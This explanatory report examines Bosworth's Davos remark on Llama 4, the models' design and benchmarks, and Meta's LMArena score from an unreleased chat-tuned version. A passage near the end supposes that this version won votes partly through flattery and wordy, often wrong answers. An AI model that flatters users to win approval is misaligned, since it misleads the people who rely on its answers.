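# Andrew Bosworth's Description of Llama 4 as a "Disappointment" at Davos, January 2026

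## What Bosworth said about Llama 4, and the background to it

Llama 4 is a family of AI models that Meta announced on 5 April 2025. The models can interpret text and images and write text, and Meta let anyone download two of them, Scout and Maverick. On 21 January 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told the technology reporter Alex Heath that Llama 4 had been a "disappointment". Heath was interviewing him before a live audience in Davos, on the sidelines of the World Economic Forum. In the same interview, Bosworth praised a new model that Meta had just given to its employees.

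### The wording of the remark

Heath writes Sources, a newsletter about the AI industry. Bosworth was one of seven technology leaders Heath interviewed on stage that week, according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*. Heath released the conversation in pieces. The first, *Why Meta did its big metaverse layoffs* (Heath, 2026), came out on the day of the interview and opened with virtual reality, since Meta had just cut a tenth of the staff in its headset division. The comments on Llama 4 followed on 22 January in a short social-media post. *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'* (Gairola, 2026) reproduced the post two days later.

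Heath quoted Bosworth as calling Llama 4 a "disappointment" and saying it "didn't have a point of view" and "wasn't amazing at anything". Heath's post presents the last two phrases as reasons for the first, but the linking word "because" is Heath's and not part of a quotation.

Gairola's article, which carries a notice that AI tools helped to produce it, also has Bosworth noting that Llama 4 "lacked a clear focus". This is a paraphrase, but it is easy to mistake for a quotation because Bosworth did talk about a "lack of focus" to a different interviewer at Davos. Road to VR's *Meta CTO* gives the passage, in which he told Ina Fried of Axios why Meta's attempt to serve every kind of user had hurt its Quest headsets.

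The full conversation came out the following week. Heath put the transcript behind a paywall in *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model* and pointed readers to a video on YouTube. His free introduction mentions the overhaul of Meta's model-building but not Llama 4. The written text of the remark available outside the paywall therefore consists of three fragments, without the question that prompted them or the surrounding sentences.

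At least the harshest word, "disappointment", does not depend on Heath's selection. Bosworth called the Llama 4 episode "a pretty public disappointment" in a July 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published the transcript in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

### Bosworth's position at Meta

Bosworth joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. His company biography, Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, credits him with building the original News Feed and with running the advertising business group while its annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion. He has led the division now called Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, since 2017 and became chief technology officer in 2022, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024).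 Semafor reports that he met Mark Zuckerberg, now Meta's chief executive, while teaching a class on AI at Harvard, where Zuckerberg was an undergraduate.

The Llama team probably did not report to Bosworth, though. In late May 2025, seven weeks after Llama 4 came out, Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, sent staff a memo dividing the company's AI work into two groups. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Cox put the Llama models in a unit called AGI Foundations, under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) If Cox was deciding the structure, the people who built Llama 4 most likely reported to him. Bosworth was close enough to the project to know how it had gone, but he could call it a disappointment without condemning his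 own department.

Bosworth's admission deserves less weight than such admissions usually do, because by January 2026 it hurt Meta very little. Senior executives rarely criticise their own company's flagship product in public, and an admission that hurts the speaker generally deserves more belief than praise does. But Llama 4's poor reception was already well known. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes the release as having damaged Meta's reputation among AI specialists. Meta had since rebuilt its AI organisation as Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Alexandr Wang, who joined when Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI.

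Bosworth also had something to gain from criticizing Llama 4. The worse it looked, the better Wang's first model would look beside it, and the easier that spending would be to defend. At a separate press briefing on the day of the Heath interview, he said the new lab's models showed a lot of promise, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* (2026). Meta's quarterly results were due a week later. His biography now also lists him as head of a newly formed group whose tasks include speeding up improvements to Meta's core models, which gives him a more direct stake in how well those models do. This motive is a reason to check his criticism against the model itself, and to be even more wary of the comparison with its successor, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

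### What a language model is, and how people judge one

A language model is a program that predicts which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a passage. It adds a token, then uses the longer passage to predict the next one. A chatbot is a language model that produces its replies this way.

The model computes its predictions using a very large set of numbers called parameters, which start out random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Meta pretrained the version of Llama current in late 2024 on trillions of tokens, with four times as much computer code as the version before it, according to a December article in Fortune (2024).

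Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. If a user asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training teaches it to answer. The developer shows the model examples of good replies, rewards replies that people or other programs rate highly, and gives it problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. Much of a model's manner, and a good part of its ability at particular tasks, comes from this stage.

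By the time Llama 4 appeared, reasoning models, a product of post-training, had become especially important. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, trying steps and correcting itself, so it uses more computing power on each reply. In a podcast interview transcribed in Metacast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg associated such models with being the best at mathematics and coding, and said Meta was building a reasoning version of Llama 4 that would come out "at some point". Scout and Maverick were not reasoning models, so they lacked a technique that mattered most in the subjects where rival companies were competing hardest.

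Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred competition mathematics problems or a collection of real software bugs to fix. Benchmark scores are easy to compare, but it is also easy to read too much into them, because a benchmark measures one kind of skill and a developer who knows the test can prepare a model for it.

Outsiders can run such tests most thoroughly on models with open weights. Weights are roughly the model's parameters, and a company that publishes them lets anyone download the model for free, run it on their own equipment and modify it (Fortune, 2026). Most of Meta's leading competitors keep their weights private and offer their models only through their own services. Meta published the weights of Scout and Maverick, so anyone with enough hardware could test Bosworth's low opinion of them. But the new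 model he praised in January 2026 was available only to Meta's employees, so outsiders could not test his praise.

### What a "point of view" could mean

Heath's published excerpt does not explain the phrase, which is most naturally read as a product designer would use it. In that sense, a model has a point of view when its makers have decided what it should be best at, and for whom, and let that decision guide the rest of their work. A company that wants to make the best programming assistant will gather more code for pretraining, focus post-training on fixing software, and accept that the model writes mediocre poetry. A company without such a preference spreads its effort around and may end up with a model that is decent at most things but not the best at any of them. On this reading, Bosworth's first complaint concerns a choice that people at Meta failed to make, and his second concerns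 the result.

His later remarks support this indirectly. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that "the era of the monolithic model kind of died" around the launch of Llama 3. He was referring to the belief that a single measure of a model's intelligence shows how good it is at everything. He described a future of many models, each with its own balance of price, speed and ability, and praised Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, for doing well on "the things we care most about". The support is indirect because he did not use the words "point of view" in that interview and was speaking nearly six months after Davos.

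The design reading fits better with "wasn't amazing at anything", which is a complaint about ability. But lacking a point of view could also mean having a bland character, which is closer to ordinary speech, and Bosworth told Kantrowitz that personality "matters a lot" in these systems.

But the earlier Llama models, including Llama 3, were also general-purpose, and Bosworth regards them as successes, so the lack of a speciality cannot be the whole reason Llama 4 failed. His comment about the monolithic model suggests that the market may have changed, so that being good all round was enough in early 2024 but not a year later. That is plausible, but it makes his complaint as much about timing as about design.

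The two complaints also call for different evidence. Whether Llama 4 had a point of view depends on what people at Meta intended, which outsiders can judge only from the company's statements and how it built and presented the models. "Wasn't amazing at anything" is a very broad claim about performance. Taken literally, it would be refuted by a single skill at which Llama 4 clearly beat its rivals. A fair test would use the rivals of April 2025, since almost any model looks unimpressive next to those released nine months later.

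### From Llama 1 to Llama 4

Some of the disappointment came from what Meta had led people to expect. The company introduced Llama in February 2023 in a research paper that McKay calls a "landmark" in *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. The largest of the first models had 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, but within days somebody leaked them and they spread online. With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta published the weights under a licence that permitted most commercial use, so businesses could build products on the models without paying Meta.

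Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, that July. Meta presented Llama 3.1 as a freely downloadable model comparable to the best private ones. Two days after that release, the investment firm Sequoia Capital interviewed Joe Spisak, who led product management for Llama, on a podcast. The full title of the episode, *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, also includes the phrase "democratization of frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

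By November 2024, thousands of companies were using Llama, including Goldman Sachs, AT&T and Accenture, according to an article on Zuckerberg's strategy in Fortune (2024). The article also reported that some investors struggled to see when the free software would begin to justify its cost. Researchers adopted the models too, and Understanding AI reports that the Llama 3 series has stayed popular with them while Llama 4 has not.

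Bosworth said in July 2026 that with the first three generations Meta "really were at the forefront". That is fair if the comparison is limited to models with open weights, but generous if it includes every model then available. Fortune reported in December 2024 that Metamate, an assistant Meta's staff used for coding and other work, still could not answer every request well without help from OpenAI's GPT-4. One person familiar with the tool rated it "at least as good as an intern", capable of basic programming but not of complicated engineering. So Llama 3 had brought Meta near the leading models but not level with them, and Llama 4 was supposed to close the gap.

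In his quarterly earnings remarks to investors in January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and added, "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead." He promised that Llama 4 would handle several kinds of media from the start and be able to act as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. He said the reasoning models were looking good too. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the remarks on his blog (Willison (2025)).

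A little over nine weeks later, on a Saturday, Meta released Scout and Maverick, calling them its "most advanced models yet" in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that it was not yet ready to release.

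## Meta's case for Llama 4 in 2025

Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Llama 4's goal was "to lead" among both closed and open models. According to the transcript, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he thought it likely that Llama and other open models would become the most capable and most popular in the world during 2025. He also expected Meta AI, the company's assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, to reach more than a billion people that year.

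At the launch in April he was a little more careful. In his announcement video, quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, he said open models would become the leading ones and that with Llama 4 "that is starting to happen". Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), mostly claimed that each released model was the best "in its class", meaning among models of similar size or cost.

### The three models

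| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Routed experts | Context window | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | Open weights |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | Open weights |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | About 2 trillion | 16 | Not announced | Still in training |

The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. VentureBeat put Scout's at about 15,000 pages. The active and total parameter counts differ because of a design called a mixture of experts, which Meta had not used in earlier Llama models.

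### How a mixture of experts works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the token draw on the tokens before it, and then a block of parameters called a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Earlier Llama models were "dense", meaning that every token went through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, some layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them.

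Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, three things happen:

1. A router, which is a small set of learned parameters, scores each of the layer's 128 routed experts for that token.
2. The token goes to the expert with the highest score. It also goes to one shared expert, which processes every token.
3. The layer combines the two results and passes them on. At the next mixture-of-experts layer, a different router makes a fresh choice.

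The word "expert" is a bit misleading. VentureBeat described the experts as smaller models specialised in different tasks and subjects, but developers don't normally assign them subjects. The router and experts learn together during pretraining, and their division of the work may not match any category a person would recognise.

Maverick's published sizes, 400 billion parameters in total and 17 billion used per token, are enough to estimate how those parameters are divided. Let C be the number, in billions, that every token uses (attention, the dense layers and the shared experts), and let R be the number in all the routed experts. Then C + R = 400. Since a token uses one in every 128 routed experts, C + R/128 = 17. So C is about 14 and R about 386. Each token therefore uses the 14 billion common parameters and about 3 billion of the 386 billion in the routed experts, leaving about 383 billion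 unused.

This greatly reduces computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, or about 34 billion for Maverick and 810 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Maverick is almost the same size but does about a twenty-fourth of the arithmetic. Meta said the design also gives better quality than a dense model for the same amount of training computation.

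Using only some experts for each token doesn't save memory, because the next token could need any of them, so they all have to be loaded. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents with nearly the same title as Meta's post, puts Scout's weights at over 200 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, holds 80 gigabytes. Scout therefore fits on one H100 only if the operator stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the parameters less precise. Meta's post mentioned this condition in brackets. Willison recorded the launch statement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of Meta's generative AI group, which said that Scout could run on a single GPU but left out the condition. Maverick needs a server with eight H100s, even in a compressed 8-bit version.

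The trade therefore suits a company with an enormous number of users much better than a hobbyist with one graphics card, because the company loads the weights once and then saves computation on every reply.

### Distillation, images and post-training

Meta attributed much of the released models' quality to Behemoth, which served as their teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that came next. If a passage reads "she poured a cup of" and the next word is "tea", the example doesn't show that "coffee" was also likely. A teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 50% for "tea", 40% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". In distillation, the smaller model learns to match those probabilities, so it gets more information from the same sentence.

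Training of this kind usually minimises a weighted sum:

w × (error against the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − w) × (error against the actual next token)

Meta said that it varied the weighting during training, but it did not publish the formula. Running Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Meta used codistillation, reusing the predictions Behemoth made during its own pretraining and running it separately only on data added later. In the summary at the top of its post, Meta credits distillation for both Scout and Maverick, but in the technical section it describes distillation only for Maverick.

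All three models learned from text and images together. An image encoder turns a picture into tokens, which join the words in one sequence, and the whole model trains on that sequence. Meta called this early fusion and contrasted it with the older method of adding separately trained image parameters to a finished text model. It pretrained the models on inputs with up to 48 images and reported good results with up to eight after post-training. Scout and Maverick could only write text and code, although in January Zuckerberg had called Llama 4 an "omni-model", a term that usually implies sound as well.

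Meta said the main difficulty in post-training Maverick was balancing image understanding, reasoning and conversation. Its engineers had found that training a model too heavily on example answers made it explore less when they later rewarded it for solving problems. So they discarded more than half of the examples, which other Llama models had classified as easy, and trained lightly on the rest. They then rewarded correct answers to progressively harder problems and finished with a short round of training on preferred and rejected replies. For Behemoth, they discarded 95% of the examples.

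### The ten-million-token window

Llama 3 could take in 128,000 tokens, so Scout's window was about 78 times as long. Stretching a window this far is difficult mostly because of attention, where the model has to represent how far apart two tokens are. Most of Llama 4's layers use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the numbers representing a token by an angle that depends on its position, so the difference between two tokens' angles indicates the distance between them. But Meta trained Scout on passages of at most 256,000 tokens, so an input of ten million contains distances far greater than any in its training.

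Meta's approach, which it named iRoPE, interleaves some layers that have no position information. These layers match tokens by content alone, so unfamiliar distances between tokens don't affect them. Meta also adjusted the attention calculation when running the model. Attention can spread so thinly across millions of tokens that the one relevant sentence gets little weight, and the adjustment sharpens it.

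The ten-million figure was thus an extrapolation to about 39 times the training length, and Meta's evidence for it was fairly thin. One test asked the model to retrieve a piece of information hidden in a very long text, which shows that it can find a detail but not that it can reason about the whole text. Another measured how well Scout predicted the next token across ten million tokens of computer code.

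A third test, MTOB, was closer to real use. The model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and then translates sentences. For translation from English into Kalamang, Scout scored 42.2 with half the book and 39.7 with all of it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Maverick, which has a smaller window, scored 54.0 and 50.8. Both models scored lower with the full book than with half. The full book fits inside Maverick's window of one million tokens, so the test didn't measure what Scout could do with ten million.

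Few customers could have used the whole context window anyway, because a model needs more memory to keep track of a longer text. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, noted in *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* that, according to Meta, 1.4 million tokens required eight H100 GPUs. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that Cloudflare initially limited Scout to 131,000 tokens and Amazon's Bedrock service limited it to 3.5 million.

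### Benchmark results and the rivals Meta chose

Meta reported the following scores, all percentages, for the released models and its earlier ones. *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces them from Meta's documentation.

| Benchmark | Scout | Maverick | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Llama 3.1 (405 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.8 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.2 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
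| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 74.3 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 73.4 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 90.6 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 69.4 | 73.4 | No image input | No image input |

I'd be hard to call Maverick's column a failure.

Maverick beat the largest Llama 3.1 model by more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond with a fraction of the computation, which is probably the strongest part of Meta's case. Scout's record is more mixed. Meta called it "more powerful than all previous generation Llama models", but it scored slightly below Llama 3.3 in programming and below both older models on MGSM. Before post-training, it also trailed the largest Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge (79.6 against 85.2 on MMLU) and mathematics (50.3 against 53.5 on MATH).

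Against other companies' models, Meta made these claims:

- Scout gave better results than Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1, from the French company Mistral.
- Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of tests. On reading charts, for example, VentureBeat gives 90.0 for Maverick and 85.7 for GPT-4o.
- Maverick roughly matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.
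- Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

Meta also cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, for an experimental version of Maverick.

None of the rivals on this list was a dedicated reasoning model. That was defensible, since Scout and Maverick were not reasoning models either and cost less to run, but it left out the strongest systems then available. VentureBeat compared Behemoth with two reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where Behemoth scored 95.0, DeepSeek R1 97.3 and OpenAI's o1 96.4. On GPQA Diamond, Behemoth's 73.7 fell between R1's 71.5 and o1's 75.7. Meta could fairly call Behemoth competitive, but it did not lead in the sense Zuckerberg had promised, because it trailed rivals on a headline test.

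### Price, speed and usefulness in Meta's products

Meta had a better argument on price. Meta's *Llama 4* page estimates the cost of running Maverick at $0.19 per million tokens across many machines, or $0.30 to $0.49 on a single server, assuming three input tokens for each output token. VentureBeat compared this with $4.38 for GPT-4o. The comparison favors Maverick because Meta estimated the cost of running the model, while OpenAI's figure is the price customers pay. But Maverick was also much cheaper at actual prices. DeepLearning.AI listed it at $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.85 per million output tokens, or about $0.38 on the same three-to-one mix, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's price. It also reported that Maverick began answering after 0.34 seconds.

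In the weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg defended the models mainly on their speed. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that users of a consumer product don't want to wait half a minute for an answer, and that a generally good answer in half a second is "a great tradeoff". He thought Anthropic had concentrated on coding and OpenAI on reasoning. Meta wanted an assistant that was quick, natural to talk to and useful throughout the day, which he guessed would become the most popular kind.

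He also rejected public benchmarks as the main measure of success. He said many were easy to game and that optimising for them had "led us astray", because it had not produced the product that Meta's users liked or used most. Meta's own benchmark, he said, was "basically user value in Meta AI". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he said Meta builds Llama "first and foremost for our use cases" and had made Llama 4 easy to steer so that it could serve as an assistant, a custom character or a shop's customer-service agent.

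This is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's later complaint that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view", because Zuckerberg had clearly described one: a fast, cheap model for everyday conversation. He did so only after the release, when critics were already pointing to weak results, so it could be a rationalisation. But Meta must have settled on 17 billion active parameters long before then, and that choice fits his account. The ten-million-token window is harder to explain this way, since few WhatsApp users need a chatbot that can handle 15,000 pages. The launch post also suggests that Meta still cared about benchmarks.

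User value is also difficult for anyone outside Meta to check. When Patel objected that it could not be compared across companies, Zuckerberg replied that Meta might be able to test other models in its product, but he offered no results. Meta AI's monthly users rose from 700 million in January to almost a billion in April. But Meta had put the assistant inside apps that billions of people already used, and Llama 4 had been out for less than a month, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from the quality of the model.

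Meta's case also rested on open weights. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that developers who use a closed model risk its owner changing it overnight or refusing their requests, whereas they can keep and modify a model they have downloaded. The licence, however, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. *The Llama 4 Herd* also notes that Meta did not grant the licence's rights to people or companies based in the European Union, although they could use products that others had built with the models.

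### What Meta had committed itself to

On Meta's earnings call of 30 April, Zuckerberg ranked the released models among the most intelligent and efficient "that anyone has built" (Meta, 2025). But in the interview that Patel published the day before, he said that Behemoth would be "our first model that's sort of at the frontier". That implies Scout and Maverick were not at the frontier, and it made Meta's goal of leading depend on models it had not yet released.

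On launch day, according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*, Zuckerberg called Behemoth "the highest performing base model in the world" and said there would be news of a reasoning model within a month. When he spoke to Patel later that month, he no longer gave a date for the reasoning model, but he said "Little Llama", a successor to the 8-billion-parameter version that had been the most popular Llama 3 model, would probably arrive within a few months.

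The claims about Scout and Maverick were easier to test because anyone could download the models. If Meta was right, Maverick should match GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in independent tests, including coding tests. Scout should understand very long documents as well as accept them. Both should give better answers than other models at the same price and speed. If benchmarks undervalued Llama 4, people should prefer it in everyday use, though Meta had the best evidence on this.

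## The charge that Meta's scores misrepresented Llama 4

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, was the closest thing to a public test of which chatbot people prefer. Users of the site vote between two anonymous answers. Llama 4's extremely high score there came from a version of Maverick that Meta had not released. When people discovered this, they became suspicious of Meta's other results too.

Critics accused Meta of advertising the score of a model nobody else could use, of trying many versions on LMArena and publishing only the best result, and of training Llama 4 on the benchmarks' own questions. Meta has more or less admitted the facts behind the accusation about the unreleased model. Researchers found good evidence that Meta tested many versions, but not of how it chose between them. The accusation about test questions comes from an anonymous post, and Meta denied it.

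### A score for a model nobody could download

Meta's launch post said that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is a chess rating system whose name is often used for LMArena's scores.) The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the score put Maverick second on the site, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

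Meta disclosed that it had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, but the disclosure was easy to miss. Meta explained only in the small print that this version was "optimized for conversationality". Experimental Maverick, which LMArena listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

Simon Willison told The Verge that second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was harsher. He called the results "fake" in *Llama 4: Did Meta just push the panic button?* and said that Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main result.

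"Fake" is too strong, because real users cast the votes. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, although voters could not tell from the label that the free model might do worse. Meta's own sentence is the worse problem, because it makes a claim about value for money using the price of one model and the score of another. Experimental Maverick also tended to write longer answers, so its replies would have cost developers more even at the same price per token.

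Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as it expected companies to, and should have stated more clearly that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. It also promised to add the released version of Maverick to the site and said it was changing its leaderboard policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. The Verge concluded that Meta had not broken an explicit rule.

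Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and described this one as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena", which makes its success on the site sound like a side effect. Zuckerberg was more candid a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of the Arena, and that the released version "has no tuning for that at all" (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

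Zuckerberg was using this as a reason to distrust the Arena. He noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he called a great model, was not near the top either, and said that such tests often favour uses that ordinary people don't have. He may well be right, but Meta had put the Arena score in the summary at the top of its launch post less than a month earlier. He also conceded the critics' point that the score came from tuning that the released model didn't have. Meta's current page for Llama 4 still lists results on other benchmarks but no longer mentions the Arena.

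### How votes become an Arena score

In each vote, the user picks the better of the two answers or declares a tie. Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face tougher opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also appears in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a positive number for its strength, and predicts that model A will beat model B with probability

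strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

So a model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. LMArena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. This gives more credit for beating a strong opponent, and it lets the site rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

The published score is a logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a gap of 400 points means that one model is ten times as strong as the other. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the chance that A wins is

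1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no gap, this gives 50%. Experimental Maverick scored 1417. If released Maverick had scored, say, 1277, the gap would be 140 points. Then d/400 is 0.35, and 10^(−0.35) is about 0.45, so voters would prefer the experimental version in 1/1.45, or about 69%, of direct comparisons. A gap of 100 points would give 64%. So even when the gap is large, the weaker model wins quite often.

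### Where released Maverick ranked

The released version of Maverick ranked 32nd after LMArena added it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that rank on 12 April, and Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) reproduced a social-media post from 11 April showing the same rank. Tech Edition adds that the model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were no longer new.

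The fall of 30 places makes the released Maverick look worse than it probably was. The Decoder noted that scores on the site are often very close together. The same ranking also put Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and few developers would have judged the two models' capabilities by that. The rank does show that voters liked the released Maverick far less than the version Meta had advertised.

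The published comparisons suggest why. The Decoder reports that Experimental Maverick consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoji. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* says its reviewer read through the comparisons and was baffled that voters kept choosing wordy, often wrong answers. That is one person's impression, and the comparisons cover a couple of thousand votes, a small part of what LMArena collects, but it fits with what happened when the site corrected for style.

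LMArena's correction, called style control, estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and removes that advantage from the scores. With style control on, Experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. The change in rank is more informative than the change in points because the correction recalculates every model's score. Fifth place was still high, so emoji and long answers can't account for all of the model's appeal. Style control doesn't correct for charm or flattery, though, so a friendly tone could explain some of the rest of its appeal.

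Experimental Maverick might simply have been better at conversation. If so, it is rather odd that Meta publicized the version voters liked much more but released another, because Zuckerberg was arguing that Meta wanted an assistant that was natural to talk to. LMArena voters are disproportionately developers, and perhaps they don't want the same things as people who use Meta AI in WhatsApp. Meta could have tested this by giving each version to some of its own users, but it has published no such comparison.

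### Twenty-seven private versions

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Experimental Maverick had been only one of many. They examined records of 2 million battles, LMArena's word for its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles directly from the site in early 2025 to identify anonymous models that companies were testing before release.

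They attributed 27 of these private models to Meta, all active in March, the month before the Llama 4 launch. Google was next with 10. LMArena also runs a separate leaderboard for questions about images, where they found another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. Since they saw only a sample of the battles, there may have been more. The figure of 27 looks fairly solid, because LMArena did not include it in a list it later published of what it considered the paper's factual errors. In the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the abstract keeps the figure but attributes it to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

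Testing several versions privately is not improper in itself. Labs normally finish a project with several candidates with slightly different strengths, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, and they need some way to choose. The problem is publishing the highest score, because a score from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck.

If 27 versions were equally good, with a true score of 1400 and a typical measurement error of 10 points, some would score around 1390 and others around 1410. If Meta picked one at random before seeing any results, its score would be right on average. But the highest of the 27 scores would tend to be around 1420, about two typical errors above the true value. A company that published only that score would overstate the model's score by about 20 points, even if every vote was honest. With two versions the excess would be about 6 points, and with ten about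 15.

Singh and colleagues put the general point as an inequality. If a provider submits at least two versions, and their measured scores vary at all, the expected value of the best score is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[scoreₖ]

This violates an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, which requires a fair sample of each model's results.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Against evenly matched opponents, the typical error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 10 points at about 1,200 votes and 6 at 3,000.

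Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer finds a better model as well as a luckier one. If the company releases that model, its customers benefit. This defence of private testing doesn't help Meta much, because the version it advertised wasn't the one it released.

### The simulation, the live test and LMArena's reply

To estimate how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of versions rose. Their reported results are inconsistent. According to the main text, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, but according to a summary box, testing 10 versions raised it by about 100.

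They also ran a live test in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had scored about equally in their internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

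Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere makes the Aya models and competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI, so it had an interest in showing that the leaderboard favoured bigger companies. The paper discloses that the project began when the team noticed that LMArena was showing users one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals'. The other authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

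In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on the spread of scores the researchers had chosen, not on real data from the site. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would need a standard deviation of about 65. The simulation illustrates how selection works but can't show how much it raised Meta's score.

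LMArena estimated that the boost would be only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would fade to nothing as new users voted. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 20 points too high by luck, for example, another 3,000 votes should cut the excess to about 10, because the new votes are not subject to the same selection. But Meta quoted 1417 on launch day, so readers saw the score before any boost could fade much.

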